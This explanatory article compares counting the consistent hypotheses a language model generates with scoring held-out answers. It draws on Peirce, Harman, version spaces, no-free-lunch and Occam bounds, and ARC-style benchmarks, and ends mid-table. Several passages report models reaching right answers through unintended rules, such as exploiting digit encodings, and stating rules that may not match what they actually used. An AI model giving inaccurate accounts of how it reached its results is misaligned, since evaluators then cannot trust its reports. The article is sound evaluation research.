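# Counting the Consistent Hypotheses a Language Model Can Generate, Compared with Scoring Held-Out Answers

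## What does it mean to count a model's hypotheses?

Researchers often test a large language model by showing it a few examples of an unknown rule and asking for the rule. They usually score its answer by held-out accuracy, which is the share of cases not shown to the model that its rule gets right. Since 2025, some groups have also counted how many different rules a model can produce that fit the examples it saw. The two scores measure different things, as a problem with three numbers can show.

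### One problem, scored twice

*GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a framework for scoring sets of hypotheses without an answer key, includes a problem in which the inputs 1, 10 and 100 all give the output 1. The task is to find the rule.

The paper gives three rules that turn 10 into 1: reversing the digits (10 becomes 01, which is 1), dividing the number by itself, and answering 1 whatever the input. Adding up the digits also works.

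| Rule | On 1, 10 and 100 | On 12 | On 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the digits | 1, 1, 1 | 21 | 0 |
| x/x | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | undefined |
| Constant 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the digits | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose a benchmark's author had digit reversal in mind and held back the inputs 12, 40, 305 and 1000, with the outputs 21, 4, 503 and 1. A model that answers "reverse the digits" scores 100%. A model that answers "always 1" scores 25%, because it gets only 1000 right. "Add the digits" scores 50%, because it gets 40 and 1000 right. If the author had the constant 1 in mind instead, "always 1" would score 100% and digit reversal 25%. x/x would also score 100%, since 0 isn't among the hidden inputs. The model is given the same evidence in both cases, and only the gold answer, meaning the answer or rule that a benchmark's authors mark as correct, is different.

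To count hypotheses instead, the tester asks the model for as many rules as it can find and runs each one on the three cases, without having to decide which rule is right. Suppose the model offers the four rules in the table and then "the number of digits". That last rule gives 2 on the input 10, so it fails. The other four fit, so the count is four and the validity is 80%.

The tester also had to decide when two rules count as different. The rules x/x and the constant 1 differ only at x = 0, so it isn't obvious that they should count as two. The count also depends on how many attempts the tester gives the model and whether the model can see its earlier answers while writing the next one.

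### The terms

An observation is an input paired with its output, shown to the model as evidence. A hypothesis is a rule, program or structure that assigns outputs to inputs, including inputs the model was not shown. The inputs needn't be numbers. For example, He et al. represent "it rained" as a function that maps the floor to "wet" and the sky to "cloudy", but returns nothing useful for "Math".

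A hypothesis *f* is consistent with the observations if *f*(input) = output for every one of them, so a rule that fits only two of three observations is inconsistent. The definition therefore assumes the observations contain no errors, which is reasonable for puzzles but much less so for laboratory data.

The admissible set is the set of all consistent hypotheses in some stated language, and the last part of that definition matters a great deal. If the language contains only constant functions, the three-number problem has exactly one admissible hypothesis. If it contains polynomials, there are infinitely many, because

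1 + *c*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 10)(*x* − 100)

equals 1 on all three inputs whatever the value of *c*. On the input 12 the product of the brackets is −1936, so the prediction is 1 − 1936*c*, and a suitable *c* will make that any number at all. To agree with digit reversal, take *c* = −5/484.

The admissible set has an older name in machine learning, the version space. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, presented an algorithm that finds every rule consistent with a set of positive and negative examples and removes rules that new examples contradict. It was used in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy. Mitchell (1997), the lecture slides for the textbook *Machine Learning*, gives an example small enough to count by hand. The data are four days, each with six weather attributes and a note of whether someone enjoyed their sport. Each hypothesis is a rule that lists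 required attribute values. The three enjoyable days share only sunny sky, warm air and strong wind, so a consistent rule can't require anything else. The other day was rainy and cold but also had strong wind, so the rule must require sun or warmth to exclude it. That leaves six rules: sun, warmth, both, and each of those three with strong wind added.

Underdetermination means that more than one hypothesis is consistent with the observations. It occurs outside puzzles too. In EEG, the recording of electrical activity at the scalp, infinitely many arrangements of sources in the brain would produce the same readings. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) give this example in *HypoSpace*, a benchmark that scores models against complete lists of admissible hypotheses.

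### Peirce and Harman

Whether a tester should score the list or the single answer depends on what the task is supposed to be, and the field has inherited an old ambiguity about that. Researchers usually call the task abduction, which roughly means reasoning from facts to something that would explain them. The term comes from the American philosopher Charles S. Peirce (1839–1914). In his schema, someone observes a surprising fact C. If A were true, C would be a matter of course, so there is some reason to suspect A.

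*Abductive Reasoning in Science* (Dellsén, 2024) lays out the standard reading of Peirce's schema, which is that it describes how people come to think of hypotheses, not how they decide which one to believe. One reason to read it this way is that the schema would be a poor guide to choosing between hypotheses. For example, a burning object goes out in a vacuum. Lavoisier's theory that burning things combine with oxygen makes this a matter of course. So does the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston into the surrounding air, since a vacuum has no air to receive it. The two theories contradict each other, but the schema gives reason to suspect that each is true.

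The philosopher Gilbert Harman introduced the other meaning in 1965 and called it "inference to the best explanation". If a hypothesis would explain the evidence better than any rival, one concludes that it is *true*. Harman suggested that "better" depends on things like simplicity, plausibility, how much the hypothesis explains and how ad hoc it is, but he said he would not go into more detail.

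Confusion over what "abduction" means comes partly from Peirce. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of abduction in language models, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) point out that he described abduction as "forming" an explanatory hypothesis in one place and "choosing" one in another. They find the same split in AI research, where some studies ask a model to pick from a fixed set of explanations and others ask it to write one from scratch.

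On the standard reading of Peirce, abduction produces a list of hypotheses, whereas Harman described it as inferring the best one, which makes the list only an intermediate step. He et al. side with Peirce for two reasons. "Best" has no agreed meaning, so a gold answer reflects the judgement of whoever wrote it. Several plausible hypotheses also usually coexist, so marking all but one of them wrong penalises sound reasoning.

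Both complaints seem right about gold answers but weaker against Harman, who held that one must be able to reject the rival hypotheses before drawing the conclusion. Three observations give no grounds for rejecting "always 1" in favour of digit reversal, and "always 1" is, if anything, simpler. A benchmark that accepts only digit reversal is therefore testing whether the model guessed the rule its author had in mind, which is different from Harman's standard.

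Dropping "best" also admits too many hypotheses. Dellsén notes that if a theory implies the evidence, then so does that theory joined to any other claim, so fitting the evidence is a very weak requirement. The equivalent in the number problem is a rule that returns 1 for 1, 10 and 100, and 7 for everything else. This is a lookup-table hypothesis, which stores the observations and assigns arbitrary outputs elsewhere. Harman's preference for simple explanations that aren't ad hoc would exclude it, but consistency alone allows it and any number of variants, so a usable count needs some further restriction.

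Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Salimi and colleagues treat abduction as two stages, generating candidates and then selecting among them, and so avoid choosing between the two philosophers. When a model answers "always 1" and the gold answer is digit reversal, held-out accuracy records a failure but doesn't show which stage failed. The model may never have generated digit reversal, or it may have generated it but selected the simpler rule. Asking the model to list all its candidates roughly distinguishes these cases, but doesn't measure how well it selects among them.

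### Older arguments for having many hypotheses

In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, a lecture from 1889, the geologist T. C. Chamberlin warned that investigators grow fond of their own first explanation, as a parent does of a child, and then notice the facts that suit it and neglect the rest. He advised them to consider several explanations at once, becoming the parent of "a family of hypotheses", so that they would have no favourite.

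Chamberlin's main example was the origin of the Great Lakes basins. Geologists variously credited old river valleys, digging by glaciers, and a downward bend in the earth's crust. Chamberlin thought all three had contributed and that the real problem was to determine how much each had done. In the benchmarks, by contrast, the hypotheses are complete alternatives, and at most one of them is the rule that produced the data. Chamberlin's argument from parental affection is also about human investigators, so it supports asking a language model for many hypotheses only to the extent that models get stuck on their first idea too, which experiments would have to establish.

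*Strong Inference* (Platt, 1964), in which rival hypotheses in the strict sense are central, credits Chamberlin and turns his advice into a procedure. A scientist devises alternative hypotheses, devises an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, runs it, and repeats the process with the hypotheses that survive. In the number problem, the obvious first experiment is to ask for the output on 12. If the output is 21, only digit reversal remains from the table, and if it is 3, only the digit sum remains. If it is 1, x/x and the constant both remain, and testing the input 0 decides between them.

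Platt values a list of hypotheses because experiments can rule out some of them, and he thinks the list needn't be long. He quotes the physicist Leo Szilard telling a 1958 conference that if biologists stopped to think about how proteins could possibly be synthesised, they would find "only about 5 different ways, not 50". Platt supports his claim that no method is faster with admired examples from molecular biology and high-energy physics, but he doesn't compare them with the work of scientists who used other methods.

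The practice of turning the list into a score comes from psychology. J. P. Guilford, who studied creativity, distinguished divergent from convergent mental production. *Structure-of-Intellect Factors and Their Tests* (Guilford and Hoepfner, 1966) defines divergent production as emphasizing "variety and quantity of output", and convergent production as emphasizing a unique or conventionally accepted best outcome. This is very close to the difference between counting hypotheses and checking one against a gold answer. The standard divergent score is fluency, which Forthmann and colleagues define as the count of all valid responses a person generates, for instance when asked for unusual uses of a knife. Chen and colleagues also call one of their measures fluency, but it is a share of a known list, and there is no complete list of uses for a knife.

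Psychologists have also counted people's scientific hypotheses. Frederiksen and Ward (1978), in *Measures for the Study of Creativity in Scientific Problem-Solving*, gave a set of tests to about 3,600 applicants to graduate school in psychology. One test presented a research finding, such as that children who weighed more at birth tended to have higher IQs, and asked for hypotheses that might explain it. Scorers counted each person's non-duplicate hypotheses and separately graded their quality. The number of hypotheses correlated only .05 with their average quality but .31 with the quality of the person's best one, roughly as expected if each extra hypothesis is another chance at a good one. The quality grades were based on four raters' judgements of which ideas were likely to be correct or deserved serious consideration. The items had no known right answers to compare the hypotheses with.

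### Existing, produced and true

"The number of hypotheses" can mean how many exist or how many a model produces. People easily mistake either count for evidence that the model has found the truth.

The number of consistent hypotheses that *exist* depends on the observations and the language used to express the hypotheses, not on the model. It is six for Mitchell's four days and infinite for the number problem if the rules can be any polynomial. Another observation can only reduce this number or leave it unchanged. Adding (12, 21) to the number problem eliminates three of the four rules in the table.

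The number of hypotheses a model *produces* depends on the model, the prompt, the number of attempts and the test for duplicates. A raw count means little without knowing roughly how large the admissible set is, since four hypotheses would be two thirds of the set in Mitchell's problem but a vanishing fraction of the polynomials. Chen et al. choose problems where they can list the set in full. This isn't possible for the problems He et al. study, so they judge a model's hypotheses by how much their predictions differ.

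Whether a hypothesis is *true* depends on what produced the observations. Suppose the rule behind the three numbers was "count how many times the digit 1 appears", which gives 1 for all three inputs, 1 for 12 and 2 for 11. A model that listed the four rules in the table would then have a higher count than a model that gave only the correct rule, four compared with one, even though all four of its hypotheses would be false.

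## Why can a hypothesis fit the evidence and fail the held-out test?

A consistent hypothesis must match the observed outputs on the inputs the model was shown, but a held-out test uses only other inputs. How well consistent hypotheses do on those inputs depends on how many there are and how they differ. In small cases, we can count the consistent hypotheses.

### Counting every function

Suppose there are *N* possible inputs and *K* possible outputs, and any function from inputs to outputs is allowed as a hypothesis. Before any evidence there are *K*^*N* hypotheses. Each observation fixes the output for one input, so after *n* observations *K*^(*N*−*n*) hypotheses are still consistent.

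For each input the model hasn't seen, the consistent hypotheses split evenly over the *K* possible outputs, with *K*^(*N*−*n*−1) of them predicting each one. Only one output is correct, so 1/*K* of the hypotheses predict it. Averaged over all consistent hypotheses, held-out accuracy is therefore 1/*K*, whatever the true rule is and however many observations the model has seen.

Suppose the inputs are the numbers 1 to 4, the outputs are yes and no, and the model is shown that 1 gives yes and 2 gives no. Then 2^(4−2) = 4 functions are consistent with both observations, few enough to list in a table.

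| Rule | On 3 | On 4 | Score if the author meant "odd" | Score if the author meant "square" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number is odd | yes | no | 100% | 0% |
| The number is a perfect square | no | yes | 0% | 100% |
| The number is 1 | no | no | 50% | 50% |
| The number isn't 2 | yes | yes | 50% | 50% |

Both score columns average 50%, which is 1/*K*. All four functions happen to have short, sensible descriptions, and the two observations give no reason to prefer "odd" to "square". A model that picks the wrong one scores 0%.

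David Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a much more general result of this kind, one of the "no free lunch" theorems. He averaged over possible true functions instead of over hypotheses. If every true function gets equal weight and error is measured only on unseen inputs, all learning algorithms have the same average error. An algorithm that always picks the simplest consistent rule therefore does no better on average than one that always picks the most complex.

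This result depends entirely on weighting every consistent function equally. Most functions on a large set of inputs have no pattern, and people don't design puzzles around those. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. With ten colours, even a 3×3 grid has a billion possible fillings, so a function picked at random from those that fit the examples would get it right about once in a billion tries. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models 1,600 new ARC-style puzzles, and the best model filled in 63% of the hidden grids exactly. The examples alone can't explain that score. The model must also be more likely to apply some consistent rules than others, and the rules it favours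 must overlap considerably with those that puzzle designers choose.

### Starting from a shorter list

The conclusion is different if the true rule belongs to a list that someone fixed before seeing the data. *Occam's Razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, 1987) gives a short proof. Let *H* be the list and |*H*| the number of rules on it. Assume that the observations and test cases are independent random draws from the same source. Call a rule bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of cases.

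A bad rule agrees with one random observation with probability below 1 − ε, so it agrees with *m* of them with probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most *e*^(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| bad rules. Adding up their chances, the probability that any bad rule is still consistent after *m* observations is at most

|*H*| × *e*^(−ε*m*).

With 1,000 rules, ε = 0.1 and 100 observations, this comes to about 0.045. So with a probability of more than 95%, *every* rule on the list that fits the observations is at least 90% accurate, and it hardly matters which one the model picks. With four observations, the formula gives about 670, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. The bound only becomes informative at 70 observations, and ARC-style puzzles typically provide about three.

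This worst-case guarantee doesn't cover four observations. Consistent rules may still be good there, but consistency alone doesn't make them good. The proof also requires the list of rules to be short compared with the evidence, and a list of every program a language model might write isn't short.

The bound uses only the length of the list, but the list's contents also matter. Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, work out exactly how many hypotheses remain for one family of rules. In a small case, each input is three bits. Each rule has a set of positions, possibly empty, and outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in those positions are 1. There are eight such rules. If 100 gives 1, the set includes the first position, and if 010 gives 0, it excludes the second. Two rules remain, one whose set includes the third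 position and one whose set doesn't. If any function of three bits were allowed, the same two observations would leave 2^(8−2) = 64 functions.

The two remaining rules disagree about 001 but agree that 110 gives 1. In general, the examples determine the answer to a new input in this family exactly when that input is a sum of inputs already seen. Determining the whole rule takes more evidence. By Alpay and Alakkad's formula, four random examples are enough about 62% of the time in the three-bit case, and eight are enough about 97% of the time. The examples can therefore settle a held-out answer without settling the rule, so if the held-out case is 110, a model that chose the wrong one of the two rules still gets full marks.

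### How many consistent hypotheses fail?

To study this question, He and colleagues ran a simulation using the hypotheses they had collected for GEAR. Nine language models had written 50,340 hypotheses as programs for 1,500 problems. Each problem had one to four observations, and 17,835 of the hypotheses fit the observations in their problem. The problems came from four existing benchmarks: two sets of grid puzzles, a set of rules on lists of numbers, and ACRE, where the solver has to work out which objects switch a machine on.

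For each problem, He and colleagues took one to four input–output pairs that the models had not seen from the benchmark, and repeated each draw five times. A consistent hypothesis passed if it got every hidden pair right. The pass rate fell as the number of hidden pairs rose, but they describe the share still passing at four pairs as "nontrivial". They chart the rates without listing them. They report in their introduction that evaluation against gold answers marks around 80% of equally plausible hypotheses as incorrect.

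In the 80% figure, "equally plausible" means only that a hypothesis fits the observations, since nobody judged plausibility in any other way. The share must also depend on how many hidden pairs the tester uses, and the figure comes without that number. The models wrote most of these hypotheses with their earlier ones in view and instructions to find something new, so many of them are later choices. An ordinary benchmark scores a model's first choice, and the share of first choices that fit the examples but fail the held-out test could be much lower than 80%.

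He and colleagues measured how much the hypotheses that passed the held-out test still disagreed. They used γ-diversity, the average number of different predictions that a set of hypotheses makes per probe input (an unlabelled input on which the tester runs all the hypotheses to compare them). On ACRE, the hypotheses that passed all four hidden pairs had a γ of about 1.5. If every prediction is either on or off, γ can't exceed 2, and 1.5 means that the hypotheses split on about half of the probe inputs. The rules that passed were therefore still very different from each other. That isn't too surprising for on/off answers, because even an arbitrary function passes four hidden pairs one time in sixteen.

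Failure on new cases can also be milder. In *ABD* (2026), a benchmark about default rules and their exceptions, models write a logical rule that has to work in several small example worlds. In one of the three settings, rules that worked in the worlds shown often failed in new ones. In the other two, the main problem was that the rules needed too many exceptions in the new worlds.

### The case for held-out accuracy

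In the simulation by He and colleagues, the hidden pairs came from the same source as the observations, so a hypothesis that gets one wrong is not the rule behind the data, however sensible it looked beforehand. He and colleagues present their result as a fault in gold-answer benchmarks, but the held-out test follows Platt's procedure, with the tester running the deciding experiment after the model has answered. Scientists likewise reject a theory that fails a new experiment, even if it fitted the earlier ones.

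The remaining complaint is narrower but still serious, because held-out accuracy gives the same zero to a reasonable guess that turned out false and to a rule that contradicts the given examples. A count of consistent hypotheses separates these two failures, since it excludes only the rule that contradicts the examples.

The gold answer also matters because a user may want the ordinary continuation, not just any continuation that fits, as when someone fills in three rows of a spreadsheet and asks software to complete the rest. ARC is designed to test for something like this. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains that ARC's puzzles rest on ideas people share, such as objects, counting and basic geometry, and on the principle that a simple combination of those ideas that fits the examples is a better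 description than a complicated one. A high score is therefore evidence that the model ranks the candidates roughly as people do.

People seem to share the ranking. Beger and colleagues tested people on ConceptARC, an easier benchmark related to ARC, with 480 test items built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". Participants got 73% of the grids right, and for 476 of the 480 items at least one person stated the rule the designers had in mind, so the gold answers in a set like this are hardly one author's arbitrary choice.

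The agreement has limits, though. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), a set of additional tests for ARC puzzles, gives an example. In one puzzle, every example grid is 3×3 with a single grey cell in each row, and the position of that cell decides the row's colour. Two earlier projects wrote generators, which are programs that produce further cases. One generator keeps to 3×3 grids. The other allows wider grids, divides each row into three regions, and colours the row according to which region contains the odd cell. Both generators fit the examples, but a solver would have little reason to think of the second rule. When models had to write out their rules as code, only about 3% of their programs passed on cases from the broader set of generators. With generators that stayed close to the original examples, the five models passed both this test and four others on between 21% and 58% of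 puzzles. The same programs can do very badly or fairly well depending on which consistent rule the tester uses to make the hidden cases.

Testers can allow for ambiguity in a few ways. The usual ARC rule gives a solver two attempts and counts the puzzle as solved if either grid is exactly right, so a solver that sees two sensible readings can submit an answer for each. In the four-number example above, one arbitrary guess at both hidden outputs succeeds a quarter of the time, and two different guesses succeed half the time. This is still held-out accuracy, with one extra guess. Two attempts can't cover three good readings, and a solver gets no credit for noticing a second reading if its first is right.

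Another way is to repair the puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues checked each of their 1,600 puzzles by hand for rules that changed between examples and for examples that allowed more than one rule. They found and corrected at least one of these problems in 6.2% of the puzzles their program first generated. A reviewer can only catch the alternatives that occur to a person, so this review ensures that people see one natural reading, but not that the admissible set contains only one rule.

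### Right answers from wrong rules

Held-out accuracy can also overrate a model. Beger and colleagues measured this directly in their 2025 ConceptARC study. They gave the 480 items to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for both the finished grid and a rule in plain English. They then sorted the rules by hand into those that fit the examples using the intended idea, those that fit using an unintended idea, and those that did not fit. Four annotators independently sorted a sample of 192 rules and agreed with one another 85% of the time on average.

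The table shows o3's results when the model received the grids as text and could run Python code. The counts are calculated from the percentages in the study.

| o3's stated rule | Right grid | Wrong grid |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the examples, intended idea | 264 | 11 |
| Fits the examples, unintended idea | 76 | 61 |
| Doesn't fit the examples | 23 | 42 |
| Missing or unclear | 0 | 3 |

Of the 117 wrong grids, 61 (52%) came with a rule that fit every example but wasn't the intended one. Since these are the rules the model submitted, this figure is probably a better guide to ordinary benchmarks than GEAR's 80%, though GEAR's is a share of consistent hypotheses and this one is a share of failures. Of the 363 right grids, 99 (27%) came with a rule that was unintended or didn't fit the examples. Gemini's share was about the same, and Claude's was about 19%.

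The table also gives a rough idea of how well one hidden grid distinguishes the intended rule from an unintended one. o3 produced the right grid 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, and 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fit. The score is therefore informative, but more than half of the unintended rules pass a test with a single hidden grid.

Many of the unintended rules relied on how the researchers had encoded the grids. In text form, each colour is an arbitrary digit from 0 to 9. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule found the least frequent values, sorted them, and returned the second smallest. That fit the examples and happened to give the right answer on the held-out test. In another puzzle, the correct rule removes the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule sorted the objects by size, broke ties by colour number,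 and removed the first two. That also fit the examples, but it gave the wrong grid on the held-out test.

Beger and colleagues also tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on the public ARC evaluation puzzles after replacing the digits with symbols such as "?" and "&". This changed only the puzzles' arbitrary labels, but the model's accuracy over two runs fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. A drop of about 14 points is what one would expect if the model had been using the digits. However, this was a preliminary test of one model, and unfamiliar symbols may simply be harder to read.

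People used fewer such shortcuts. About 7% of their correct grids came with an unintended or ill-fitting rule. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the participants saw coloured pictures and had no digits to exploit, and the researchers couldn't classify 19% of the participants' rules. Excluding the unclassified rules raises the human figure to about 9%, which is still a third of o3's.

A stated rule might not be the one the model used. In o3's text answers, the rule described the grid in 98% of cases, which makes the rules reasonable but not conclusive evidence. In *MIRAGE*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) instead asked for the rule and the answer separately. Their puzzles are short lists of digits that a hidden rule transforms by adding, copying, swapping or overwriting entries, or by applying a simple formula to them. The model sees five examples and, depending on the task, either states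 the rule or gives the output for a new input.

Models usually gave the right answer more often than they stated the right rule. On lists of three digits, GPT-4o stated the right rule 41% of the time and gave the right answer 68% of the time. For Claude 3.5, the figures were 44% and 79%. On lists of five digits, Claude 3.5's gap widened, with 22% for the rule and 65% for the answer. There were exceptions, such as GPT-4 on lists of eight digits, which stated the right rule slightly more often (46%) than it gave the right answer (42%).

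Models might score higher on answers than on rules because answers are easier to guess. To test this, Li and colleagues showed models three examples and altered one so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's rule accuracy fell from 50% to 13% and its answer accuracy fell by a similar proportion, from 66% to 15%. Models that were guessing blindly wouldn't have been so sensitive to the examples, so the test rules out that explanation. Giving an answer can still be easier than stating the rule for other reasons, including underdetermination. MIRAGE compares the stated rule with the rule that generated the data, so a different rule that fits all five examples is marked wrong, even though it may still give the right output when the model is asked for an answer.

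Li and colleagues' own explanation is that models rely on examples close to the new input. They tested GPT-4o on lists of five digits and varied how far the examples were from the test input. The model got 84% right when every digit of every example was within 1 of the corresponding test digit, 66% with randomly chosen examples, and 49% when every digit was more than 1 away. A model that had answered one input correctly from nearby examples was also usually right on that input's close neighbours, but less often on inputs further away. Newer models may behave differently from these 2024 ones, but for any model, hidden cases that resemble the examples are a weak test of the rule.

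Using more hidden cases helps. Mondorf and colleagues gave each puzzle ten, and their best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten on 93% of puzzles but all ten on only 23%. With one hidden grid per puzzle, the score would have been close to the 63% average, and readers couldn't have seen that spread. More observations also help, as the finite-list bound would suggest. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles, and it solved all ten hidden cases on 2% of puzzles when given three examples per puzzle and on 58% when given 24.

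However, extra cases of the same kind won't expose every wrong rule. In one ConceptARC puzzle about stacked shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This rule has nothing to do with being at the bottom, but it gave the right answer on all of the puzzle's test grids. It would have failed only on a grid where some other shape filled the smallest share of its box.

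A model can also find the right rule and still give a wrong answer. When o3 received the ConceptARC puzzles as images, it stated the intended rule on 40% of items but produced the right grid on only 29%, often because it misread the picture. Beger and colleagues found a similar gap in text when they ran their PotARCin tests on five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model had to write the rule as code, judge whether new pairs of grids followed it, make up a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to an input. When a model wrote a correct program but failed at judging, making up a pair or working backwards, its program matched its wrong answer only 21% of the time. So in most of these failures, the model had found the right rule but didn't follow it.

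## How is the count taken when the valid hypotheses cannot be listed?

When a puzzle has too many consistent rules to list, a tester can't say how many a model missed. GEAR instead runs the rules the model did produce on thousands of new inputs and compares the outputs. The tester doesn't need to know the correct outputs.

### From a puzzle to a set of programs

Each puzzle in GEAR's four source benchmarks has training pairs, which a solver normally sees, and test pairs, whose outputs it normally has to predict. GEAR pools the two groups and draws one to four pairs as the observations. Pooling provides more pairs to draw from when a puzzle has only a handful. Varying the number of observations shows how a model's hypotheses change as the evidence grows.

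Because of this pooling, GEAR reserves no case for testing. A pair that the benchmark's author meant as the test question may appear among the observations, so GEAR's results aren't comparable with scores on the original benchmark. A model that sees a single pair from an ARC puzzle also has a much less constrained problem than the one the author designed. He and colleagues used the undrawn pairs as the hidden cases in the simulation described earlier, but those pairs don't affect GEAR's scores.

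The first prompt gives the model the observations and asks for a one-sentence hypothesis and a Python function that implements it. The function can use only Python's built-in operations and must return something. The prompt also forbids hard-coding and asks for logic that works beyond the given pairs, although GEAR has no separate test for hard-coding.

The tester can run the function and check whether it returns the right list, whereas people could disagree about whether the sentence "keep the larger numbers" fits a given pair. The sentence is useful in the next prompt, which repeats the observations, briefly describes the model's earlier hypotheses, and asks for a new one that is "distinct in underlying principle" from all of them. GEAR therefore uses chained sampling, meaning that the model writes each hypothesis with its earlier ones in the prompt. Without that list, a model might well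 keep producing the same rule.

GEAR then checks each new hypothesis and calls it bad if it has any of three faults. Python can't parse or run it, or it gets an observation wrong, or it adds too little to the model's earlier hypotheses. The last check uses the probe inputs. For a new function *f*, GEAR calculates

cov(*f*) = (number of probe inputs on which *f* matches at least one earlier hypothesis) / (number of probe inputs)

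and calls *f* bad if the result is 0.8 or more. With ten probe inputs, a function that repeats earlier predictions on seven of them passes, and one that repeats them on eight fails.

The model stops work on a problem after its third bad hypothesis. Some stopping rule is necessary, since a model could otherwise repeat itself forever, and He and colleagues preferred this one to a fixed quota because a quota would stop a strong model that could still produce good hypotheses. The number of hypotheses therefore depends on the model's performance instead of being set by the tester, which complicates the diversity scores.

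### The scores

The consistency rate, or validity, is the share of the model's hypotheses that reproduce every observation. GEAR calculates its other scores from only the consistent hypotheses.

Let *S* be the set of probe inputs and |*S*| its size. For each hypothesis *f*, let *P_f* be the set of its predictions, where a prediction is a probe input paired with the output that *f* returns. If *f* crashes on an input, *P_f* has no prediction for it. The generalizability of *f* is

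g(*f*) = |*P_f*| / |*S*|,

which is the share of probe inputs on which the function returns anything at all. Machine-learning researchers usually mean something much stronger by generalization, namely getting new cases right. A better name comes from Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *AbductionBench*, a framework that runs 27 abduction datasets under a common protocol. They call GEAR's measure "prediction-domain coverage". It penalises functions that handle the observations but fail on everything else.

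γ-diversity puts the predictions of all *k* consistent hypotheses together:

γ = |*P*₁ ∪ *P*₂ ∪ … ∪ *P_k*| / |*S*|.

Identical predictions count once in the union, so γ is the average number of different outputs per probe input. If every function returns an output for every probe, γ ranges from 1, when all the hypotheses agree on every probe, to *k*, when no two agree on any probe.

β-diversity compares the hypotheses two at a time. For hypotheses *f* and *h*, the dissimilarity is

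1 − |*P_f* ∩ *P_h*| / |*P_f* ∪ *P_h*|,

the share of their combined predictions that only one of them makes. β is the average of this over all pairs, and it runs from 0 to 1.

He and colleagues illustrate the two measures with a pair of hypotheses that agree on two thirds of the probe inputs. Digit reversal and the digit sum, from the problem with 1, 10 and 100, also agree on two thirds of the inputs if the probes are 0, 40 and 12.

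| Probe input | Reverse the digits | Sum of the digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | 21 | 3 |

The two rules make four different predictions on three inputs, so γ = 4/3. They share two of the four, so β = 1 − 2/4 = 1/2.

Here β is 1/2 even though the rules disagree on only a third of the inputs, because each disagreement adds two predictions to the union and each agreement adds one. If two functions disagree on a fraction *d* of the probes, then β = 2*d*/(1 + *d*), which is larger than *d* unless the functions agree on all of the probes or none of them.

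The Greek letters come from ecology. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) explains them for machine-learning readers with forests that contain the same 50 species. In one forest, every small plot might hold all 50, while in another each plot holds only a few. Both have the same pooled diversity, γ, but the first has more diversity within each plot, α, and the second has more difference between plots, β. In GEAR, each hypothesis corresponds to a plot and each prediction to a species. A function makes at most one prediction per input, so the equivalent of α is the function's coverage.

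### Choosing the probe inputs

All the diversity scores depend on which inputs the tester uses as probes. He and colleagues chose them separately for each benchmark.

In List Functions, the solver works out a rule that turns one list of whole numbers into another. The tasks come from a study that tested people on 250 such rules, according to *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026). The inputs are lists of up to 15 numbers between 0 and 99, which allows more than 10³⁰ lists. About 99% of these have the maximum length, so He and colleagues sampled by length instead of drawing at random from all of them. They took the empty list, all 100 lists with one number, and 1,000 random lists of each length from 2 to 15, for a total of 14,101 probes.

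The method for ACRE, the benchmark about switching on a machine, is much the same. Its objects come in eight colours, three shapes and two materials, which makes 48 types. The 7,049 probes are the empty list, the 48 single objects and 7,000 random lists of up to eight objects.

Random sampling works badly for grid puzzles, because a grid with randomly coloured cells is noise. For these puzzles, He and colleagues used every distinct input grid in each benchmark's official files, which gave 767 grids for Mini-ARC and 4,826 for ARC-2025 (the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles). *DiARC* (2026) describes Mini-ARC as a compact set with 5×5 grids, and ARC-AGI-2 as a harder successor to the original ARC in the same format.

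Almost all the probes for a grid puzzle therefore belong to other puzzles. A rule about stacked shapes has to run on thousands of grids that have none. Two such rules might agree on those grids only because both programs return a grid unchanged when it has no stacked shapes, or disagree because of a programming detail irrelevant to the puzzle. He and colleagues call their choice pragmatic, and it's hard to think of an alternative that would work for every puzzle with little effort.

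Random lists have a different problem because they seldom contain any particular number. GEAR's prompt includes a sample function that returns [6] if the list contains a 6 and [0] if it doesn't. On lists without a 6, it gives the same output as a function that always returns [0]. Only about 8% of the List Functions probes contain a 6, so the pair would have a γ of 1.08, and GEAR would reject whichever one came second as a repeat. If half the probes contained a 6, γ would be 1.5 and both would pass.

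The probes are the same for every model. He et al. fixed the random seed and committed to publishing the probe sets, so anyone who runs the same functions should get the same scores. No human or language model has to judge whether two hypotheses are similar.

### Results for nine models

He and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and 2025. Two of them, OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini, are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks.

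| Model | Consistency rate | γ | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 72% | 2.27 | 0.49 |
| o4-mini | 67% | 2.33 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25% | 1.19 | 0.22 |
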